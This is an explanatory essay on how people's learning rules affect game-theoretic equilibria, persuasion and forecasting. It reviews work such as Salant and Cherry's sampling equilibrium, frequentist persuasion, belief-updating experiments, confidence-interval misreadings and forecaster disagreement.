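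More generally, any rule under which seeing more drivers shifts beliefs towards more driving has exactly one sampling equilibrium, as long as the cost rises with α. If the rule is consistent, this equilibrium approaches the Nash share as samples grow.

The learning rule also affects who drives. In the Nash equilibrium, the people who benefit most from driving are the ones who drive. When each person asks one colleague and uses maximum likelihood, their decision depends only on the colleague's answer, so the drivers are a random half of the population. Their average benefit is 0.5 and the cost is 0.06, so the total gain is 0.22 per person in the population. If the half who benefit most drove instead, the gain would be 0.34. The gain in the Nash equilibrium is only 0.26, because drivers ignore the delays they cause to others.

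### Competitive markets, status goods and jobs

The same calculation applies to producers who have to guess the market price. Suppose their costs range evenly from 0 to 1, each can make one unit, and the price is (1 − Q)⁴ if a share Q of them produce. In the Nash equilibrium, 28% produce and the price is 0.28. If each producer instead asks one other and estimates Q by maximum likelihood, those who ask a non-producer expect a price of 1, and all of them produce. Half of all producers then produce, the price is 0.06, and 94% of those who produce lose money.

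Salant and Cherry find that unbiased rules lead to oversupply if the price is a convex function of supply, and to undersupply if it is concave. In this example, a uniform prior and one observation lead to slight undersupply, with 26% producing and a price of 0.29.

The learning rule can determine whether a seller should keep buyers uninformed. In another of Salant and Cherry's examples, a monopolist sells a status good that loses value as more people buy it. The monopolist earns 0.060 if buyers know how many others will buy, but 0.17 if each asks one person and uses an unbiased rule, because those who find a non-buyer believe the good is exclusive. The monopolist therefore prefers to keep buyers uninformed. But if buyers start from a uniform prior, those who find a non-buyer still expect a third of the population to buy. The highest possible profit is then only 0.03, so the monopolist would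 do better by telling everyone how few people buy.

Salant and Cherry also apply their method to a labour market where workers and firms decide whether to search for each other. Even when everyone searches, poor matching lets only a fraction μ of possible jobs form. In one version, employment is μ² when each side knows how many on the other side are searching, and μ³ when each worker asks one firm and each firm asks one worker. If μ is 0.8, employment falls from 64% to 51%.

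### What sampling equilibrium assumes

These results assume that people sample at random from the whole population and take the answers at face value. Someone who asks only colleagues in the same car park will overestimate how many people drive, however many they ask. The results also assume that people don't think about how others decide. Salant and Cherry note that if people reasoned about this correctly, they would work out the true share and the Nash prediction would hold.

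A population can reach the equilibrium gradually. In Salant and Cherry's model, newcomers replace some of the population each period, sample the previous period's choices, and then make a choice that they keep. In the driving example, the share of drivers converges to the sampling equilibrium from any starting point if newcomers replace less than a fifth of the population each period. Sawa and Wu (2023), in *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics*, prove a similar result for Bayesians in two-action games.

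The sample size is fixed here, but people might ask more colleagues when the decision matters more. In *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (2022), players choose how much to sample, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium as the cost of sampling falls towards zero.

Different people may also use different rules. If half the drivers use maximum likelihood and the other half use a uniform prior, and each asks one colleague, the equilibrium share is 0.59. An analyst has to know how common each rule is to calculate this share, whereas Liang's framework doesn't require that information.

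### Persuading someone who learns from past cases

The learning rule can also change what other people choose to reveal. In a standard model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the correct verdict. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor accuses all of them, and also accuses a share z of the innocent. A Bayesian judge who knows z will convict an accused defendant if guilt is at least 50% probable, which is true when z is at most 3/7, or about 43%. The prosecutor therefore sets z to 3/7 and gets convictions in 60% of cases. The judge is right 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

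Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, consider a judge who doesn't know z and doesn't think about the prosecutor's motives. The judge looks at some past cases in which the truth came out, and convicts if at least half the accusations in them were correct. If those cases contain no accusations, the judge acquits.

Accusing 43% of the innocent is now a bad strategy because, even in a large record, the share of correct accusations would fall below 50% about half the time, and the judge would then ignore the prosecutor. By accusing slightly fewer innocent people, the prosecutor can make a large record almost certain to look credible. The table shows the prosecutor's best choice for records of different sizes.

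| Past cases | Share of innocent people accused | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% |
| 5 | 39% | 72% |
| 20 | 24% | 82% |
| 100 | 28% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 70% |

When the record contains a single past case, the prosecutor's honesty doesn't affect how likely the judge is to believe an accusation. The judge convicts if the earlier defendant was guilty and acquits otherwise, so the prosecutor may as well accuse everyone. With somewhat larger records, the prosecutor has to be more honest. With very large records, the observed share of correct accusations is so precise that the prosecutor can safely lie almost as often as in the Bayesian model.

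Sood and Best prove that the prosecutor's strategy and payoff approach the Bayesian benchmark for any consistent learning rule. They also prove that the prosecutor is most honest at some finite record size if the rule's errors approach a normal curve in large samples. More data would always help the judge if the prosecutor never changed strategy, so a finite record can be better only because the prosecutor responds to its size.

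The choice between the observed frequency and Laplace's rule does not change these verdicts, as long as the record contains an accusation, because both rules reach one half in exactly the same cases. It would matter to a judge who convicts only when guilt is at least 90% probable. If all past accusations were correct, a judge who uses the observed frequency needs only one past accusation to convict, while a judge who uses Laplace's rule needs eight.

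### Can honesty hurt when interests agree?

Sood and Best also argue that a sender may have reason to group rare cases with common ones, even if both sender and receiver want the same outcome. Suppose a nurse labels patients for a new doctor. Half have condition A, 45% have B and 5% have C. Each condition has a treatment that always cures it, and the treatment for B also cures 90% of patients with C. The doctor learns what the labels mean from ten past patients, and gives the treatment for A when a label is unfamiliar, because A is the most common condition.

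If the nurse uses a separate label for C, that label has only a 40% chance of appearing in the record. When it doesn't appear, patients with C get the treatment for A, which doesn't help them. If the nurse uses one label for both B and C, the doctor almost always gives the treatment for B, and about 90% of patients with C recover. Patients with B do equally well either way. The separate label becomes better once the record has about 45 patients.

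This supports the idea, but the example in Sood and Best's preliminary draft does not. The example has four equally likely states and a record of four cases. Sood and Best value full honesty at about −0.09 and a message that reveals nothing at 0.11. Under the rules they describe, however, full honesty is worth 0.76. A given state's message appears in the record with probability 0.68, which leads to a payoff of 1. Otherwise the receiver takes the default action, which is worth 0.24 on average.

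Their general result has a related problem. In the game they use to prove it, the default action already suits the states the sender is supposed to group together, so sending separate messages is never worse than grouping them. Grouping helps only when the default is bad for the rare state, as it is for patients with C.

### Which equilibria last?

In the driving example, people want to do the opposite of what most others do, and there is only one equilibrium. When people want to do the same as others, there are often several equilibria, and the learning rule affects which ones remain.

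Suppose that when two people meet, each gains 3 if both use a new messaging app, 1 if both use an old one, and nothing otherwise. The new app is the better choice if more than a quarter of people use it. Everyone using the old app is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switched alone would be worse off. With exact information, this equilibrium is stable, because if 1% of people tried the new app, everyone else would still prefer the old one.

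By contrast, newcomers who ask three people and use maximum likelihood choose the new app if they find even one user, because they then estimate its share to be at least a third. If 1% of people use the new app, about 3% of newcomers find at least one user, and the app spreads until everyone has it. If newcomers ask five people and find one user, they estimate its share at only 20%, so they need to find at least two to choose it. When 1% of people use the app, only 0.1% of newcomers do, and it dies out. It spreads only if it starts with more than about 13% of the population.

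*Sampling best response dynamics* (2015) gives a general condition under which a population moves to one action from almost any starting point. This happens if newcomers sample k people and the action is the only best choice whenever at least 1/k of people take it.

Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025) also study other learning rules in *Statistical Inference in Games: Stability of Pure Equilibria*. They show that with any unbiased rule, a population in a strict Nash equilibrium stays there if nothing disturbs it, but may not return after a small disturbance. They provide tests for stability and, for maximum likelihood, an index of how strong each equilibrium is.

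Izquierdo and Izquierdo apply these tests to weakest-link games, in which a group's result depends on the member who makes the least effort. Suppose a person samples ten others, finds one who makes little effort, and estimates the share of such people at 10%. The estimated chance that at least one partner makes little effort is then 10% in a group of two but 61% in a group of ten. If working hard costs half as much as a good result is worth, this person will keep working hard in the small group and stop in the large one. They find that stability depends on group size and the cost of effort in a way that agrees with experiments.

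What people sample also affects their choices. Instead of asking what others do, they could try each action a few times and choose the one with the best payoff. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) compares the two methods in games where each side wants to be aggressive only if the other gives way. If an equilibrium in which one side is always aggressive and the other always gives way is unstable when people ask what others do, it is also unstable when they try each action themselves, but the reverse is not always true.

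*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) adds random errors in people's choices to the errors in their samples. In large samples, people then behave as if the payoffs themselves had changed. One change comes from the curvature of the payoffs, as in the driving example, and another favours actions whose estimated payoffs vary more. When each person samples only one other, there is a single equilibrium, even in games with several Nash equilibria, and the population reaches it from any starting point.

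Bayesian newcomers can destabilise an equilibrium that is stable under maximum likelihood. In the messaging example with a sample of five, a newcomer with a uniform prior who finds one user of the new app estimates its share at 2/7, which is above the quarter needed to choose it. When 1% of people have the new app, about 5% of newcomers find at least one user and choose it, so it spreads. If these Bayesians sample only one person, universal use of the old app is not an equilibrium at all. A newcomer who samples a user of the old app still estimates the new app's share at a third, and so chooses it even though nobody has it yet.

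## Which learning rules do people and research teams use?

An analyst who wants to predict whether a new messaging app will spread needs to know which learning rules people use. Researchers can only observe what someone believes after seeing particular data, so they have to infer which rules could have produced that belief, and usually several could have.

### Do people notice the size of a sample?

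In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a region where 1,000 babies are born each day. People estimated the percentage of days on which the number of boys would be up to 50, 50 to 150, and so on. Other groups answered the same question for 100 babies and for 10. All three groups gave the same distribution, even though the share of boys is between 45% and 55% on almost every day with 1,000 babies and varies widely with 10.

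*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews this and later work. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found the same neglect of sample size for 10, 1,000 and a million coin tosses, even though they paid people for accuracy and asked each person about all three.

People understand something about sample size, but whether they apply it depends on the question. In one experiment, students compared two centres, one measuring the heights of 25 men a day and the other 100, where the national average was 5 feet 9 inches. Only 8% knew that the smaller centre would have more days with an average above 6 feet. When another group had to say which centre's average would be closer to the national one on a particular day, 59% correctly chose the larger centre.

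The way researchers ask a question also changes the answers. In a study of 308 undergraduates, students gave exactly five heads in ten tosses an average probability of 28% when they saw all eleven possible results together, and 34% when they saw that question alone. The correct figure is 25%. When the students judged each result separately, their probabilities added up to 165%. A learning rule, as Liang defines it, returns probabilities that add up to 100%, so an analyst who fits one to these answers is simplifying them.

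These questions are about what a known process will produce, so they reveal mistakes about the likelihood but not how people combine it with a prior. Benjamin and his colleagues have a model that connects the two. In it, people expect tosses of a fair coin to behave as if someone had first swapped it for a coin whose chance of heads was picked at random, with an average of 50%. They therefore believe that even a million tosses could easily give 60% heads.

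Someone who thinks this way never becomes certain. Suppose a coin has either a 50% or a 60% chance of heads, and for each possibility the replacement's chance of heads follows a Beta distribution worth ten imaginary tosses. Even after endless tosses, half of them heads, this person considers the result only 1.25 times as probable with the fair coin as with the other. If they started at even odds, their probability that the coin is fair levels off at 0.56. This rule isn't consistent, so an analyst who includes it with consistent rules loses Liang's large-sample guarantee.

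### Weak and strong evidence

In most learning experiments, researchers give people a known prior and likelihood, then compare their answers with those given by Bayes' rule. Benjamin's review concludes that people usually change their beliefs too little. But in the comparable experiments it covers, a single observation pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) also tested much weaker evidence. A computer randomly chose one of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, in known numbers. Over 12 rounds, each of 500 participants saw one card at a time from a chosen deck and gave the probability that it came from each deck.

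Let S be the logarithm of the odds that a card gives in favour of one deck, starting from even odds. On average, participants behaved as if this number were

0.88 × S^0.76.

The table turns this formula into probabilities.

| Correct probability after one card | Probability implied by the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |

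People overreacted to cards worth less than 0.64 and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. A follow-up with another 500 people used priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 and found the same pattern. Participants gave the prior almost exactly the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

The results rule out maximum likelihood for most people. That rule picks the deck with more cards of the observed suit, so anyone who put probability 1 on its choice would have answered 100% every time. The results are weaker evidence against Bayes' rule. Augenblick and colleagues show that a Bayesian who can only roughly judge how strong the evidence from a card is would average their own estimate with the strength of a typical card. The 0.76 would then be the weight on their own estimate, on a logarithmic scale.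 The same answers can therefore come from a biased rule or from Bayes' rule with an extra source of uncertainty. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers varied more and weaker in later rounds, after practice, which supports the second explanation.

The pattern also appears outside card games. Five hundred basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of an imaginary game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. To test real markets, Augenblick and colleagues used the fact that if a Bayesian starts with a probability of 1/2, the squared changes in that probability must add up to 1/4 on average by the time the outcome is known. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks. Prices also depend on traders' attitudes to risk, so this is weaker evidence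 about beliefs than the experiments are.

Participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, which suggests a rule somewhere between Bayes' rule and raw frequencies. With two mirror-image decks, a Bayesian considers only the difference between the number of spades and diamonds, so four spades and one diamond are equally strong evidence as ten spades and seven diamonds. Someone who goes by frequencies finds the first sample, with 80% spades, much more convincing than the second, with 59%.

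Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a related mistake with rare events, in which people fail to see that two weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an event has a 1% probability, and each of two independent signs is ten times as likely to appear if the event occurs as if it doesn't. One sign raises the probability to 9%, but both together raise it to 50%.

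### One person, two reactions

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to information when they inferred the underlying state, but overreacted to the same information when they forecast a future outcome. This is a problem for any account based on a single belief, because if someone's belief about the state moves too little, a forecast calculated from that belief should also move too little. These participants must have reached their forecasts in some other way.

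*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes the same split in the wider literature. Experiments on inference mostly find underreaction, while surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction, especially at long horizons.

One possible explanation is limited attention. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) model people who simplify a problem and then process it imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex environments. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from the strength of evidence they are used to and adjust it only for the features they notice. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern in the card experiment, but the pattern may not hold when people neglect several. If this is right, an analyst can't apply a rule from one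 setting to another without knowing what people notice in each.

### When nobody knows how reliable the evidence is

If people hold sets of priors, evidence of unknown reliability can widen a precise probability into a range, an effect called dilation. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ambiguous information and dilation*, tested this prediction with bets on a draw from an urn whose contents participants knew. Participants then received a message about the draw, which was true or false depending on a draw from a second urn with unknown contents.

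Under prior-by-prior updating, the message should make people who dislike unknown odds value the bet less and people who like them value it more. The 2019 version of the paper reports that those who disliked unknown odds didn't change their valuation, while those who liked them raised theirs substantially.

Dropping priors that predicted badly wouldn't necessarily explain this any better. If the first urn is half red and half blue, every prior gives the message "red" a probability of 1/2, however reliable the message is, so a likelihood threshold removes none of them. The lack of dilation then counts against both kinds of updating, at least for people who judge bets by their worst case.

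Other rules fit people who didn't change their valuation. They may have ignored the message, or started from a single prior under which it was as likely to be false as true. Neither rule explains why people who like unknown odds raised their valuations, so the two groups may have used different rules.

*Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Yucheng Liang, 2025) examined how people respond to sources whose accuracy might be high or low. If a source is equally likely to be right 50% or 90% of the time, a Bayesian treats its reports as 70% accurate. People in a laboratory reacted less to such reports than a Bayesian would, especially when the news was good. Share prices also reacted less to earnings forecasts from analysts without a track record.

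Caution about unknown odds explains only part of this result. Someone who starts at a probability of 1/2 and updates under both accuracies ends up with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 after good news and 0.1 to 0.5 after bad news. If they act on the lowest probability, they ignore good news by staying at 0.5 and overreact to bad news by dropping to 0.1. Participants reacted too weakly overall, so Yucheng Liang also proposes that people are generally insensitive to sources of uncertain accuracy.

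People also depart from Bayes' rule when they know how accurate a source is, so an experiment on hard-to-interpret signals needs a comparison group. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2024) gave some participants signals of known accuracy and others signals that were harder to interpret. The second group departed significantly more from Bayes' rule.

Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a general attitude to uncertainty. Epstein and Halevy found a link between people's reactions to unclear signals and their attitude to uncertain odds, measured indirectly through bets with several stages of chance. Yucheng Liang's earlier thesis (2020) found no correlation between how people reacted to sources of uncertain accuracy and how they valued bets with uncertain odds. If there is no link, someone's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem don't predict how they will learn from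 an unfamiliar source.

### How researchers read confidence intervals

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six statements about a 95% confidence interval. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false, including the statement that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between the two limits.

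On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 statements, master's students 3.24, and first-year students with no training in statistical inference 3.51. Someone guessing by coin toss would accept three on average, so we can't tell from these averages alone whether people held a firm but mistaken view or were mostly guessing.

Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that respondents may have understood some statements in a sense that makes them true. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that these readings don't fit the theory behind the intervals. Other critics argued that a questionnaire with only false statements could have produced the result. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues ran a new survey that included statements they considered correct, and got very similar answers. This makes the questionnaire's wording a less likely explanation,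 but it doesn't show which belief people form from an interval.

People who agreed with the statement about probability may have confused coverage with belief, or they may have had a flat prior, which makes the statement correct in some problems. The survey can't show how people spread their probability inside the interval, or whether they rule out values outside it. An analyst therefore has some reason to admit beliefs with 95% of their probability inside the interval, but much less reason to admit only beliefs that lie entirely inside it.

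A better test would use an example where coverage and probability differ, such as the lost submarine. When the two bubbles are half a metre apart, a Bayesian with a flat prior gives the 50% confidence interval between them only about a 5% probability of containing the hatch. People's bets on whether the hatch is there would show whether they rely on the 50% or the 5%.

### Why professional forecasters disagree

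Economic forecasters see much of the same public data, and their jobs depend on interpreting it. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree*, studied monthly forecasts of US growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. Forecasts for each year began two years before it ended, and between 15 and 33 forecasters took part at any time. The table shows the average spread of their forecasts, measured by the standard deviation in percentage points.

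| Months ahead | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The forecasters disagreed most when they had the least information about the year, which suggests that they had different views of the economy's long-run average. Those views should matter most in long-range forecasts, because the economy tends to return to its average. Private news about the economy today helps to forecast next month but is little help in forecasting growth in two years, so differences in private information should matter most at short horizons.

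The forecasters also tended to keep their relative positions. In forecasts up to a year ahead, those in the most optimistic third about growth stayed there the following year 63% of the time, compared with 33% if positions changed at random. Patton and Timmermann found no statistically significant role for private information, but they did find one for different long-run views. More experienced forecasters disagreed about as much as less experienced ones.

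This is fairly strong evidence against a common prior and a common model. It can also help an analyst choose a set of priors. Patton and Timmermann estimate that forecasters' long-run views of growth have a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points. If those views follow a normal curve, as their model assumes, a set of priors whose means span 1.5 points would include the views of about 95% of forecasters.

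The data can't separate different priors from different models. A published forecast also isn't necessarily the mean of the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who would rather be too high than too low will publish a higher number than a colleague who has the same belief but not that preference, and Patton and Timmermann cite evidence that such differences explain some of the disagreement about inflation. Their model also fits inflation poorly in the last few months of the forecast horizon, when forecasters disagree more than it predicts.

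*Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) found that forecasters' disagreement about quantities such as growth and unemployment rises by about 40% in recessions. Patton and Timmermann suggest that forecasters rely more on their long-run views and less on recent data during recessions. A rule with a fixed weight on the prior would not capture this shift, but a Bayesian who considers recent data less reliable in a recession might also rely more on the prior.

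### Statisticians with the same data

The mathematician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys told Fisher in 1937 that they would disagree about a particular inference only "once in a blue moon". Van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues (2019) ran a small test of this claim in *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*, in which two frequentist and two Bayesian teams analysed the same two data sets however they chose.

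The first data set was about cetirizine, an allergy drug. Of the 181 women who took it during pregnancy, 14 had babies with birth defects, compared with 97 of the 1,685 women who didn't take it. The second data set compared stress with activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain, in 13 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder.

| Team | Drug and birth defects | Brain activity and stress |
|---|---|---|
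| Lakens and Hennig (frequentist) | p-value of 0.37 | p-value of 0.047, before correcting for other tests |
| Morey and Homer (frequentist) | Odds 37% higher, p-value of 0.29 | Correlation between 0.01 and 0.85 |
| Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers (Bayesian) | Bayes factor of 1.8 for an effect | Bayes factor of 3.9 for an effect |
| Gelman (Bayesian) | 2 percentage points higher, standard error of 2 | Slope of 0.6, standard error of 0.4 |

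All four teams, frequentist and Bayesian, considered both data sets inconclusive. But teams that reach the same verdict can hold very different beliefs. Gelman expected most drugs to change the rate of birth defects by less than one percentage point. If we represent this by a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the data raise the expected effect to only about 0.1 percentage points. The other Bayesian team's main estimate is an increase of about two percentage points.

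The choice of prior also changed which hypothesis the data favoured within a single team's analysis. For the drug, Gronau, van Doorn and Wagenmakers got a Bayes factor of 1.8 in favour of an effect when they considered only harmful effects and expected them to be modest. With a wider prior that also allowed for a protective effect, the Bayes factor was 1.6 in favour of no effect. Neither result is strong evidence.

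The frequentists' verdict similarly depended on how large an effect they considered important. Lakens and Hennig could firmly reject an increase of ten percentage points in birth defects, which would make the drug "safe" by that standard. But they thought that even five points would probably be unacceptable, and their 95% interval extended to six. During the discussion, Lakens suggested that analysts might differ more within each school than between schools.

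Two data sets are too few to show how often frequentists and Bayesians disagree. Van Dongen and colleagues chose data without an obvious answer, and Hennig wondered whether the teams would have differed more if the data hadn't made it so easy to stay noncommittal. Unlike most researchers who analyse their own data, the teams had no stake in the results. A harder test would use data like the 10,000 coin tosses in Lindley's paradox, where standard frequentist and Bayesian tests support opposite conclusions.
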